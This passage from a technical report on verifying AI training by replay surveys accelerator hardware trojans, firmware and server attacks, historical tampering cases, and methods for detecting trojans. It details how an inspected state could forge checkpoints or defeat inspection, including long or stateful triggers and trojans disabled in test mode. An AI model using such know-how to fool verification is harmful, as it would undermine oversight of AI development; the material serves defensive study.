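The chance is less than one in 10<sup>30</sup> even with only 100 weights and a generous tolerance of half the radius. Real errors do not scatter evenly, so the formula is only an illustration, but large models have billions of weights. In practice, a forger has to control nearly all of them.

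The forged checkpoint must also be consistent with any other readings the inspector takes, such as the model's error at each step or the machine's running time and power use, and those readings must look normal. A large model does not fit on one accelerator, so each altered chip would hold only part of the checkpoint and would have to forge that part.

Mixing altered chips with sound ones would make coordination harder for the forger, but would also make the altered chips harder to find. Baker and colleagues consider a similar mixture in a different scheme, where the chips certify what they are running. They suggest that each compliant chip request a certificate signed by the inspector from its neighbours. This would expose a chip that lacked the required protocol, but not a trojan in a chip that had a genuine certificate.

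### Published accelerator trojans

The published trojans for AI accelerators target inference, and most of them make a model misclassify its input. An attacker usually has to insert the trojan before the target model exists, and a forger of checkpoints would have the same problem. *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a trojan that the attacker can program after the chip is in use. The attacker obtains the model, works out which few parameters to change, and loads the replacements into the trojan.

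An accelerator of this kind cannot hold the whole model at once, so it receives it in pieces. The trojan compares the incoming data with a stored list and replaces the parameters that match. In the demonstration, this made a traffic-sign classifier classify a stop sign as a right-of-way sign if the image contained a particular pattern. The copy of the model outside the chip never changed, so it would still pass a cryptographic check. In a replay, the machine could likewise confirm that a checkpoint matched its hash and then calculate with different parameters. Warnecke and colleagues assumed that the attacker would have to reach the device again to program it, for example through a remote update or during a car's routine inspection. A state that supplies the data for a replay can already reach the device through that data.

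In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) divided the attack between the model and the chip. They altered a few of the model's neurons, its basic computing units, so that one to three of them gave unusually large values when an image contained a small square. On an ordinary chip, the model still classified these images correctly. The trojan in the altered chip only had to check a few bits of those neurons' values and, when the values were large enough, raise the score of the attacker's chosen answer. An inspected state that wrote the model and designed the chip would control both halves of such an attack. On an accelerator that runs many different models, the state would also need the compiler, the software that translates the model into instructions, to send those neurons to the altered circuits.

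In *FINN-Tro*, Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026) attacked the design software. FINN is an open-source tool that converts a trained network into circuits for a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that users can configure after manufacture. Their altered version added a counter that changed the network's answer on every fifth image, or on every image from the fifth onwards. FINN's own simulation missed the trojan because it tests one input and then resets the circuit, so the count never reached five. A longer simulation would probably have exposed this version, but an attacker could set the count much higher.

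*Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (Heidary and Joardar, 2026) describes an attack on multiply-accumulate units, the circuits that multiply pairs of numbers and add up the results. Each multiplier contains many small adders. Swapping an adder's inputs leaves the sum unchanged, but it can put some transistors under electrical stress for longer, so that they age faster and slow the circuit down. Once the delay exceeds the safety margin that manufacturers allow for ageing, the multiplier starts to make mistakes. The attack adds no circuitry, and the chip gives correct answers when it is new.

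| Work | Platform | Models | Size of the change | Largest effect | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnecke and colleagues | Commercial accelerator design, the Xilinx Vitis AI DPU | Traffic-sign classifier | 0.24% more circuitry, 30 replaced parameters | Reliable misreading of signs in images that contain the pattern | Evades checks on the stored model; the team considers reverse engineering the only practical test |
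| Amgain and colleagues | Circuits synthesised for a 45-nanometre process, without a manufactured chip | Three image-classification networks | Up to 0.10% more area and 3.39% more power | 93–100% of images with the pattern misclassified | Evaded the model-level defences in the study; no hardware tests |
| Ahmed and colleagues | PYNQ-Z1, a small FPGA board | Two small image classifiers | Up to 6.71% more logic elements and 7.49% more storage elements | Accuracy down from 92.96% to 10.12% on handwritten digits | Missed by FINN's simulation |
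| Heidary and Joardar | Simulated multipliers in a 22-nanometre process | Image, graph and language models | Rewired adders, no added area | Up to 64% loss of accuracy after four years | No detection experiments |

The evidence on detection is weaker than the evidence that the trojans work. Amgain and colleagues call their hardware trojan undetectable, but they tested no hardware detection methods. They argue that normal variation between chips would hide such a small circuit, and that engineers could not test enough inputs to trigger it. Ahmed and colleagues also expect the extra resources to be hard to notice, though an inspector comparing the chip with a clean build of the same design might well notice a 6.7 per cent increase in logic. Heidary and Joardar acknowledge that rewiring more adders makes visual inspection more likely to reveal the attack.

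### How far this is from data-centre training

Nobody has shown that these attacks would work on a data-centre accelerator during training. The 30 parameters that Warnecke altered were 0.069 per cent of the model, which implies that it had about 43,000 in total. Large language models have billions. Amgain and colleagues exclude commercial GPUs and focus on specialised chips for small devices. Heidary and Joardar expect their attack to work on the arithmetic circuits of GPUs, but they did not simulate a GPU.

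The attacker's goal in these experiments is also much easier than producing a false checkpoint. An image classifier picks from a fixed list of answers, at most 1,000 in the HAMLOCK tests, so an attacker can change the outcome by raising one score. A false checkpoint needs the right value for practically every weight after a series of training steps. Inference also doesn't calculate or apply weight updates, as training does.

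These attacks are better evidence that a modified accelerator could cause false alarms and breakdowns. A counter like the one in FINN-Tro could make an honest replay fail, and rewired adders could make a machine unreliable after years of use. This ageing would be slow in a replay machine that ran only during inspections, because the damage depends on how long the transistors spend under stress. If chips with the same rewiring also did the original training, the inspected state's own cluster would wear out first.

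HAMLOCK and Warnecke's trojan come closer to what a shared alteration would require, because patterns in the data can activate them and they change numbers inside the chip. No one appears to have published a demonstration of a hardware trojan that defeats a training replay. This is only modestly reassuring, because replay proposals are recent and few researchers have had a reason to attack one.

### Firmware and server attacks

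An attacker can also corrupt an AI system without changing any silicon. In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium published a demonstration of attacks on the firmware and software of computers that run AI models. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes the work as a partnership with Nvidia. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, reports that the easiest target is the server that controls the accelerators (the host machine), including its operating system and graphics drivers.

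A Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, describes two results. In the first, researchers remotely changed a model's weights, which raised its estimate of the probability that China would invade Taiwan. In the second, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Eclypsium said that such attacks could take less than a minute and were not specific to Nvidia's hardware. Nvidia replied that the industry already knew of these scenarios and that strong memory protections would block them.

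International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes Eclypsium on an "integrity gap" between the model someone has checked and the version running in memory. A replay has the same gap, because malicious software could change the starting checkpoint after the machine has checked the checkpoint's hash.

Servers have several places to hide such software. Most have a baseboard management controller, a small separate processor that lets administrators control the machine remotely even when it is switched off. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's security team found 18 vulnerabilities in these controllers' firmware and developed nine working attacks.

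For an inspector, malicious firmware differs from a trojan mainly in that it can change after delivery. An attacker does not need access to a foundry and can write the malicious code once the false declaration exists. The code can also use the server's full memory and processing power, so it could find and copy the declared result much more easily than a small circuit could. However, the inspector can reinstall the software and compare the firmware with a reference copy, whereas a trojan survives both measures.

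The inspector has less control over firmware when the accelerator comes from the inspected state. Accelerators commonly accept only firmware that carries the designer's digital signature, so the inspector may have to run code that the inspected state wrote. The inspector could ask for the source code and check that it produces the same firmware, but would still have to trust the chip to run that firmware correctly.

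An attacker could also combine a hardware trojan with a program hidden in the inspected state's files. The A2 trojan changed one bit to give an ordinary program full control of a processor. A similar trojan in a replay machine would only have to give control to the hidden program, which could then forge the checkpoint. The inspector could find clean firmware on the machine beforehand and still receive a false result. The program could not copy a declared result that the inspector had kept off the machine, but it could still leak secrets or stop the replay.

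## Known cases and accusations of tampered chips

There is no publicly confirmed case of a foundry secretly adding a trojan to a customer's chip. Osborne notes that counterfeit chips slip into global distribution, but counterfeiters mostly want to sell poor parts at a good price. Public evidence of deliberate tampering by governments or companies comes from a handful of cases, most of which involve something other than altered silicon.

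### Undocumented access in the ProASIC3

The best-documented case concerns the ProASIC3, an FPGA that the American company Actel designed in 2002 and launched in 2005, according to eeNews Europe. Microsemi later bought Actel. Customers load their own circuit design into the chip as configuration data, and many, including weapons makers, need to keep that design secret. Actel assured them that the chip had no circuitry for reading the data back out, so nobody could do it.

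Skorobogatov and Woods showed in *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip* (2012) that the chip did have such circuitry. They tried the possible commands on its JTAG port, a standard connection for testing, while measuring the chip's power draw. One undocumented function required a 128-bit key. They estimated that conventional power analysis would take about 2,000 years to find the key, but their own more sensitive method took about a day. The key unlocked the configuration data and let them rewrite protected memory. Using other hidden functions as well, they recovered a design from a chip after erasing it.

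Skorobogatov and Woods concluded that the backdoor was deliberate because it had its own key, which was much better protected than the chip's main encryption key, and because Actel's design software contained traces of the feature. They found the same backdoor in the company's other chips of this type.

Microsemi's reply appears in Schneier's *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (2012). The company said the feature was an internal facility for factory testing and failure analysis, that it was disabled in all shipped devices, and that only someone with the customer's passcode could enter it. The researchers answered that the passcode protected the facility only if customers programmed a special fuse, which the company had not told them about. They added that their method could extract the passcode anyway.

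The security researcher Robert Graham thought both sides were partly right. In Errata Security's *Chinese/military backdoor* (2012), he criticises Microsemi for avoiding the main point, that outsiders could read data the company had called unreadable. But he saw no proof that the feature was a backdoor rather than a security layer that customers had failed to switch on. According to Skorobogatov's *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, Microsemi later confirmed to the researchers that they had found the factory test interface. That settles what the circuit was for, but a test interface that overrides the customer's security is still a serious weakness. Nobody has shown that anyone meant harm by it, which would have to be true for it to count as a hardware trojan.

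The case became famous for a different claim, that Chinese manufacturers were putting backdoors in American chips, which blogs reported after an early draft leaked in May 2012. Skorobogatov says that the papers never accused China, which is true of the published one. But the web page where he says this also reproduces an earlier letter to government bodies, which opens with British fears of Chinese cyber attacks and describes the chip as "manufactured in China". Graham considered it highly improbable that a foundry had added such a complex function. He thought a foundry could more easily have flipped a single bit to re-enable a function that Actel had meant to disable, though there is no evidence that this happened either.

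An inspector who found a similar function in a rival's accelerator would also struggle to assign blame. Skorobogatov and Woods point out that an outsider usually cannot tell who inserted an undocumented feature or at what stage.

### The Supermicro allegations

In October 2018, Bloomberg's *The Big Hack* alleged that Chinese spies had compromised almost 30 American companies, including Apple and Amazon, by having tiny chips added to server motherboards from Supermicro, a Californian server maker. If the allegation were true, the tampering would have happened during board assembly and would not have required any change to the processors or other chips already on the board.

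Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the story. CyberScoop's *DHS, Apple push back on Bloomberg supply chain story* reports that the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials by Apple and Amazon. That is weaker than a finding that the attack never took place, but governments rarely comment on such stories. Supermicro (2018) then told customers that an outside investigations firm had found no malicious hardware on a sample of its boards. The sample included the type of board pictured in the article and boards that the named companies had bought. Supermicro commissioned the work and did not name the firm in its letter, and a clean sample cannot rule out a few altered boards elsewhere.

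Bloomberg never retracted the story, and in 2021 it published a sequel, *The Long Hack*, which reported three main incidents (Robertson and Riley, 2021). In the first, the Pentagon found in 2010 that thousands of servers were sending network data to China because of code hidden in the chips that start the machine. In the second, a Chinese hacking group breached Intel's network in 2014 through a server that had downloaded malicious software from a supplier's update site. In the third, the FBI warned companies in 2015 about an extra chip on one manufacturer's equipment. Only the third resembles the original allegation. Supermicro (2021) rejected this account too and quoted the National Security Agency (NSA), which said it could not confirm that "this incident" ever occurred.

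Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*, observed that the sequel relied heavily on anonymous or second-hand sources and did not try to support the earlier claims about Apple and Amazon. Hackett also asked why none of the alleged chips had turned up in public. Schneier (2018), in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, had already found the attack plausible but doubted that it was real, because a large operation would have produced a photograph of a chip by then. This reasoning works well for a component soldered to a board, since anyone with a reference board can look for one, but it would be much weaker for a few altered transistors inside a processor.

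Nobody appears to have presented one of the alleged chips as evidence since. News outlets still repeat the allegation, most recently because Supermicro's servers are involved in a separate case. Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro fires several employees following investigation* covers that case, the alleged smuggling of $2.5 billion worth of AI technology to China, which has nothing to do with implanted chips.

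### Crypto AG and tampering in transit

Governments have rigged equipment by other means. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. In February 2020, the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported, based on an internal CIA history, that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970. The Germans sold their share in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry confirmed the main facts later in 2020.

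The owners had the company weaken the encryption methods, which did not require altering any silicon. Messages looked properly scrambled, but American and German codebreakers could read them far more easily than customers expected. Friendly governments could buy secure models, while most other customers received rigged ones. The rigged machines worked as designed, so comparing one with its blueprints would not have revealed a fault.

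Crypto AG kept its secret despite considerable suspicion. Some of its own engineers noticed weaknesses, and Iran arrested one of its salesmen in 1992 and held him for nine months, but many governments kept buying the machines. For an inspector, the case is a better example than any foundry attack of what a state can do when it controls the designer. It shows that a few people can keep such an arrangement going for decades inside a working business, although a cipher machine is far simpler than an accelerator.

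Another proven method is interdiction, in which spies open equipment on its way to the customer. According to Bloomberg's 2018 article, documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden show that American agencies favour this method. One of these documents, published in 2014, includes a photograph of NSA staff opening a box of Cisco network equipment. Interdiction lets an agency choose its target and tamper with the equipment without the manufacturer's knowledge. It would suit an attack on a replay machine, though seals and custody records offer some protection.

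### The H20 and the location of chips

The most prominent accusation about an AI chip came from China. Nvidia made the H20, a less powerful relative of the H100, to comply with American limits on exports to China. On 31 July 2025, shortly after the American government agreed to let H20 sales resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain what it called backdoor security risks in the chip. The regulator pointed to calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and said American experts had described Nvidia's location and remote shutdown technology as mature.

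Nvidia denied that its chips had a backdoor that would let someone control them remotely. In an August 2025 blog post, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the chips also contained no kill switches or spyware, and argued that building them in would give hackers a permanent weakness to exploit. The Chinese regulator does not appear to have published a technical finding. Officials nevertheless discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, though they probably also wanted to help domestic chipmakers.

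The American proposals are real, which made the accusation at least plausible. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, is meant to stop the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allows for facility inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chips. Under the strictest option, a GPU would signal its location when it comes online.

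In the usual design for such signals, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures the time *t* for the round trip. If signals travel at speed *v*, the chip's distance from the server satisfies

*d* ≤ *vt*/2.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot make it arrive sooner. The secret key prevents another machine from answering in the chip's place.

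A chip can answer such a message without accepting commands, so location verification is not a kill switch. But a foreign buyer has trouble confirming that the chip accepts no commands, because the designer writes and signs the firmware. Location verification also requires contact with an outside server, which an inspected state would forbid in a sealed replay room.

In November 2026, MIT Technology Review interviewed Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the act. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) relays Foster's account that Nvidia's representatives said "of course we can do this" about chip tracking but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the proposed requirements "new,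 untested, and potentially infeasible".

Foster's account describes what Nvidia could build, and does not show that the H20 or any other chip secretly reports its position. Some coverage confused these claims. In *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?*, an article on the Israeli site ynet, קאהאן (2026) writes in the subheading that Nvidia can track its AI chips, but in the text that it could install a system to do so. Nvidia openly offers a related tool, Fleet Intelligence, announced in December 2025, which lets customers monitor chips across their data centres (Newsroom America, *Media Monitor*, 2026). Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

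Commercial interests influence the testimony on both sides. Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), citing NBC, reports that three companies that wrote to Congress in support of the bill develop location technology themselves. The chipmakers who oppose the bill fear losing exports.

In early December 2026 congressional leaders were preparing to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The Chip Security Act had been a candidate. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) quotes Senator Jim Banks as saying that the package includes legislation from Senator Tom Cotton, who introduced the act in the Senate, so its location requirement is probably in the package. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill. If it passes the bill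 with that requirement, China will be able to cite an American law whenever it objects to American accelerators, including any that an inspector brings for a replay.

### How much the record can support

The lack of a confirmed foundry trojan would be reassuring if people were likely to find one, but current methods can miss small changes. Suppose that *n* unrelated trojans exist and that the public learns of each with probability *d*. The chance that none has come to light is

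(1 − *d*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If there were 20 trojans, each with a 1 per cent chance of exposure, the chance that none would be exposed is 82 per cent, so the absence of a public case would be weak evidence against their existence. If each had a 20 per cent chance of exposure, the chance that none would be exposed is about 1 per cent, and the absence of a public case would be strong evidence that there were not that many trojans. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real chance of exposure. It is probably low, because few buyers examine their chips closely and an intelligence agency that found a trojan might keep it secret in order to study it.

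There are also good reasons to think such trojans are rare. A manufacturer cannot remove a trojan from chips it has already sold, so the evidence stays in customers' hands for years. Skorobogatov and Woods note that fixing a flaw in the silicon means replacing every affected chip. Even an unproven accusation can be expensive. Supermicro's shares lost about 40% of their value on the day Bloomberg published its story, and Michael Riley, one of the reporters, told NPR (2018) that companies might have to ask whether to make their products somewhere else. A foundry caught sabotaging a customer's design could expect greater damage to its business. Spies usually have cheaper options, such as malicious firmware or tampering with hardware in transit, that put far less of the manufacturer's business at risk.

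These costs matter less to a government that owns the company or can give it orders. The CIA and its German partner accepted the risk to Crypto AG because they valued the intelligence more than the business. A state hiding a forbidden training run might accept a similar risk, especially if its accelerators sold mainly at home and few foreign customers could examine them. The record therefore gives ordinary chip buyers some reason to think that foundry trojans are uncommon, but it is much less reassuring for an inspector whose replay machine contains chips from a designer with a strong reason to deceive that inspector.

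## Finding trojans by testing and measurement

An inspector who plans to replay training segments on a rival's accelerator would like to check the chip without destroying it. The inspector can feed it test inputs and compare the outputs with correct ones, or measure its power use, timing and electromagnetic emissions. If the designer cooperates, the inspector can also examine the design files. Researchers have found trojans with all of these methods, but mostly in circuits far smaller than an accelerator. They have often relied on a golden chip, one that the tester knows is unmodified.

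### Functional testing

A functional test can reveal a trojan only if one of the test inputs activates it. Suppose that a trigger needs 24 internal signals to take particular values at the same moment, and that random inputs make each signal equally likely to be 0 or 1. The trigger then fires with probability 2<sup>−24</sup> in each clock cycle, or about once in 16.8 million cycles. At a billion tests a second, that takes about 17 milliseconds on average. With 64 signals, the average wait is

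2<sup>64</sup> / 10<sup>9</sup> ≈ 1.8 × 10<sup>10</sup> seconds ≈ 585 years.

Testing many chips in parallel shortens the search, but the attacker can easily offset this with a longer trigger. If 100,000 accelerators shared the work, they would hit the 64-bit trigger in about two days. They would need about 25 million years to hit a 96-bit trigger, which requires only a few dozen more gates.

Triggers with memory can be even harder to set off. If the 24-bit condition above has to occur enough times to fill a 16-bit counter, random tests would take about 18 minutes to set off the trigger. If the condition has to hold for three consecutive cycles, they would take about 150,000 years.

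Signals in real circuits are rarely balanced between 0 and 1, which helps the attacker. Eight independent signals that are each 1 in 1 per cent of cycles will all be 1 at once every 10<sup>16</sup> cycles on average, or about every 116 days at the same testing speed. Test engineers can choose inputs that force each signal to its rare value many times, but they need the netlist to do so. A cooperative designer could also add storage cells that make the rare values more common.

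Even an activated trojan may escape notice if it only reads the chip's signals and leaves every output correct, as Jin and Makris note in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint*. An attacker can also disable the trojan whenever the chip is in test mode, according to *HOST Hardware Trojans III* (2017), lecture slides from the University of New Mexico. Engineers then have to test the chip in normal operation, where they have less access to its internal signals.

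An inspected state that can hide a pattern in its training data could use a trigger of 128 bits or more, which random testing would practically never reproduce.

### Side-channel fingerprinting

A dormant trojan still affects the chip's physical behaviour. The UNM slides give the power that a chip draws as

*P* = (½*CV*<sup>2</sup> + *QV*)*fN* + *VI*<sub>leak</sub>,

where *V* is the supply voltage, *f* the clock frequency and *N* the amount of switching. *C* and *Q* describe the electric charge that each switch uses up. The last term is leakage, which depends on the number of gates and not on whether they switch. Extra gates therefore add to the leakage even when the trojan is inactive, and slowing the clock makes that share of the power easier to see.

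Power use is one side channel, a physical effect from which an observer can infer what a chip is doing. *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting* (Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues, 2007) adapted side-channel analysis from code-breaking to the search for trojans. The tester runs a fixed set of tests on a few chips from a batch, records their power use, temperature or electromagnetic emissions, and builds a statistical model of the results, called a fingerprint. The tester then takes these chips apart layer by layer and compares them with the original masks. If they match, they were golden chips and the fingerprint is valid. The tester runs the same tests on the rest of the batch, which stays intact, and flags any chip that does not fit the fingerprint.

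The main difficulty is that small differences in manufacture make some transistors faster or leakier than others, so no two genuine chips are exactly alike. Averaging repeated measurements removes random measurement noise but not these differences. Agrawal's team therefore worked out the patterns in which genuine chips usually differ and looked for anomalies outside those patterns, where genuine chips are nearly identical.

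Agrawal and colleagues tested the method in power simulations of encryption circuits, with manufacturing variation of up to 7.5 per cent either way. They report that they could detect trojans 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the main circuit. The smallest they tried took up 0.01 per cent of it. Jin and Makris judged the method useful when the trojan is fairly large and variation fairly low, but doubted that it would find small trojans in complicated chips made with newer processes.

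Du, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Self-Referencing*, give a simple formula that explains the limit. If a tester compares the supply current of different chips,

sensitivity = (*I*<sub>trojan</sub> − *I*<sub>golden</sub>) / (*I*<sub>varied</sub> − *I*<sub>golden</sub>).

Sensitivity is the extra current that the trojan draws in an otherwise average chip, divided by the difference that ordinary manufacturing variation makes to a clean chip's current. If the trojan adds 0.01 per cent and variation accounts for 7.5 per cent, the sensitivity is 1/750, so the trojan can't be detected from the raw current. Doubling the size of the chip roughly halves the trojan's share of the current and makes it even harder to find.

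The smallest trojan in the 2007 simulations was 0.01 per cent of the size of its chip. In Nvidia's H100, which has about 80 billion transistors, that share would be 8 million transistors, so a trojan of 1,000 transistors would be 8,000 times smaller relative to the chip. Agrawal and colleagues expected that finding smaller trojans in chips with even tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require companies to change how they design chips.

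### Measuring parts of the chip

One way to detect a small trojan is to measure smaller parts of the chip. Jin and Makris used timing, because a trojan that is tiny compared with the chip can still noticeably delay the one path it sits on. They simulated 990 genuine copies of an encryption circuit and 800 copies with trojans, and varied the gate delays by up to 7.5 per cent. For each copy they calculated 10,432 path delays, reduced these to 64 sets of three numbers, and checked whether each set fell within the region the genuine copies occupied.

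In a circuit equivalent to just 3,147 simple gates, delay measurements detected every trojan that altered a signal, although each took up only 0.13 per cent of the circuit. They were less reliable at detecting a trojan counter nearly six times as large, because it only read a signal without altering it and barely slowed it.

Du and colleagues compared regions of the same chip. Neighbouring regions tend to share manufacturing variations, so the ratio of their currents varies less than the currents themselves. In a small arithmetic circuit, the currents in the adder and the subtractor rose and fell together as the simulated manufacturing conditions changed, but a trojan in the subtractor broke this pattern. The team reports finding trojans that took up less than 0.01 per cent of the area in experiments that included a processor of about 100,000 transistors.

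This comparison might suit an accelerator well, because its arithmetic units are nearly identical. A trojan that a foundry added to one unit could stand out against the others. A designer could defeat the comparison by putting the same trojan in every unit.

Other methods build the measuring equipment into the chip. The UNM slides describe an experiment by Aarestad and colleagues on 45 chips made in a 65-nanometre process. They imitated trojans that drew between 8 and 62 microamperes and measured the current at four power connections. Calibration circuits under the connections helped them correct for differences between chips and detect more of the imitation trojans.

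Pintur (2025), in *Mitigating Hardware Trojan Risks in the Global IC Supply Chain*, used a network of ring oscillators, small loops of gates whose speed changes with local electrical conditions. The network separated all the clean 28-nanometre devices from those with a standard test trojan. These results on real silicon are encouraging, but an inspector would have to rely on sensors that the rival had designed. Manufacturing variation also remains a problem for newer methods, and *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations* (2026), which applies machine learning to power measurements, lists it among the main obstacles.

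### The missing golden chip

An inspector can use a fingerprint to find chips that differ from the rest. If a foundry doctored one chip in a thousand, a small sample used to make the fingerprint would probably be clean, and the doctored chips might stand out against it. But if the designer put a trojan in every chip, the fingerprint would include the trojan's power use and every chip would pass.

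Dissecting the sample would not solve this, because the rival's masks would contain the trojan too. Buying the same model from another seller would not help either. Du and colleagues allow simulations to replace golden chips when setting the limits of normal variation, but an accurate simulation needs the netlist, which the rival would have to supply, and data about the manufacturing process, which would have to come from the rival's foundry.

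Fingerprinting would still help an inspector who had established by other means that a few chips were clean. The inspector could compare other chips with those few while keeping the other chips intact, though this would only reveal trojans large enough to measure. Fingerprinting could also help show whether someone had replaced the chips in a replay machine between inspections.

### Methods that need no golden chip

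*COVERT* (Hasan, Paria et al., 2026) proposes a way to test commercial processors whose design is secret. Processors that run the same instruction set (the basic commands available to software) share many internal events, such as a division by zero or an attempt to read a misaligned memory address. An attacker might use the rarer events to trigger a trojan. COVERT therefore finds rare events in an open-source processor and writes programs that should also cause them in the commercial one.

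The process begins with ordinary benchmark programs running on a simulation of the open-source design. For each single-bit signal, COVERT calculates

θ = min(*p*<sub>0</sub>, *p*<sub>1</sub>),

where *p*<sub>0</sub> and *p*<sub>1</sub> are the shares of time that the signal spends at 0 and at 1. A low θ means that the signal is nearly always in the same state. For groups of wires, θ is the share of cycles in which their value changes. COVERT then traces each rare signal back to the instructions that affect it. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, describes the corresponding event and writes a program to cause it. If the program fails, the model receives the error and tries again.

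Hasan and colleagues developed the programs on an open-source processor called mor1kx Cappuccino and treated two others as the secret targets. Marocchino has the same instruction set but a different internal design. PicoRV32's instruction set is similar but not identical, so the team had to translate the programs. Among events with θ of 0.05 or less, the programs caused 253 of 304 on Marocchino (83 per cent) and 86 of 101 on PicoRV32 (85 per cent). For triggers that combine several events on Marocchino, coverage ranged from about 60 per cent in the part that fetches instructions to nearly 100 per cent in the decoding and arithmetic parts.

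These figures are less impressive than they first appear. The paper's abstract calls the events the rarest 5 per cent, but the threshold is that a signal is active in less than 5 per cent of cycles, and 304 of Marocchino's 779 events meet it. On a chip running at a billion cycles a second, a signal active in 5 per cent of cycles is active 50 million times a second. The experiments measured whether the programs caused the events, not whether a tester would then notice a trojan's effects. All three processors were simulated open-source designs, so the team could look inside them to count the events.

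COVERT would be difficult to apply to an accelerator because no open-source design appears to implement the instruction set of Nvidia's or Huawei's accelerators. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge that coverage falls when the target has features missing from the open design. Newer language models would probably write better test programs, but they could not reliably guess what a rival had added to a secret chip.

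Electromagnetic measurements can use the chip's own normal behaviour as the reference. In *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans*, Tahghigh and Salmani (2026) held a small probe over an FPGA to record its electromagnetic emissions while it encrypted data. They converted each recording into an image of its frequencies over time, extracted the main features with an image-recognition network, and grouped the recordings with a statistical model. A second, clearly separate group suggests that the chip sometimes behaves unusually.

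The method separated normal from trojan activity for the trojans Tahghigh and Salmani inserted, but the trojan has to be active during the test. In one experiment, a sequence of four inputs about halfway through a run of 1,000 triggered the trojan, which then stayed on, so roughly half of the recordings were abnormal. Under the decision rule, a device is suspicious only if at least 20 per cent of its activity looks abnormal. But Tahghigh and Salmani expect that a triggered trojan may appear in only 2 to 5 per cent of recordings, and the rule would miss a trojan that rare. If the trojan never switches off, there may be no normal recordings for comparison. Separate work on that case includes *Reference-Free Spectral Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Always-on Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) and *Cross-Scale Persistence Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Reference-Free Detection* (2026).

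### Formal checks of the design

An inspector with access to the design files can look for a trojan without having to set it off by chance. Different files allow different checks:

| File | Checks it allows | What those checks miss |
|---|---|---|
| Description code | Simulation and proofs about the chip's behaviour | Anything that design software, an employee or the foundry adds later |
| Netlist | Proof that it matches the code, and searches for unusual circuits | Changes to the layout or the manufacturing process |
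| Layout file | Conversion back into a netlist for comparison | Changes that the foundry makes to the masks or the silicon |

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a circuit behaves for every possible input. One form, equivalence checking, proves that a netlist computes the same function as the description code, so the inspector need not rerun the design software. It can expose a trojan added between the two stages, but not one that was already in the code.

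Property checking tests the design against a rule, such as "the secret key never influences this output". In bounded model checking, a program called a solver searches for a sequence of inputs that would break the rule within a fixed number of clock cycles. A 64-bit trigger is much less of an obstacle here, because the solver can often work out the required value from the circuit. But a trojan that waits for a 32-bit counter to fill acts only after 4.3 billion cycles, far more than such a search normally covers.

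*VeriChat* (Saha, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI assistant that checks a design's code, simulates it and runs bounded model checking. In a case study, the assistant was given the description code for an S-box, a small component of an encryption circuit that replaces one value with another according to a fixed table. It found a hidden key leak in the S-box and proved that the leak existed.

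*Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2025) identifies four difficulties with using formal methods on industrial chips. Proofs take more computation as the circuit and the number of its possible internal states grow. Engineers have to write and maintain complete rules for the circuit's behaviour. Many checks need a trusted reference design, and a failed check may not show which gates are responsible. For an accelerator, an inspector could probably write an exact rule for a single multiplier, but it would be far harder to write one for the whole chip, including its memory controllers, power management and debugging features. A trojan could hide in any behaviour that the rules left out.

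### Learned detectors

Machine learning could reduce the need for complete rules. A netlist is a graph of gates connected by wires, so a graph neural network can learn to recognise suspicious parts of it. Researchers usually train these detectors on TrustHub, a public collection of circuits with and without trojans. The largest TrustHub circuits have tens of thousands of gates, whereas commercial chips commonly have tens or hundreds of millions of standard cells.

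Popryho and colleagues tested whether detectors trained on TrustHub would work on larger designs. They made seven test designs with 30,000 to 1.78 million nodes and up to 9.68 million connections. They inserted trojan-like circuits into each design, around signals that are hard to control or observe. These circuits had harmless payloads, so the team could publish them safely.

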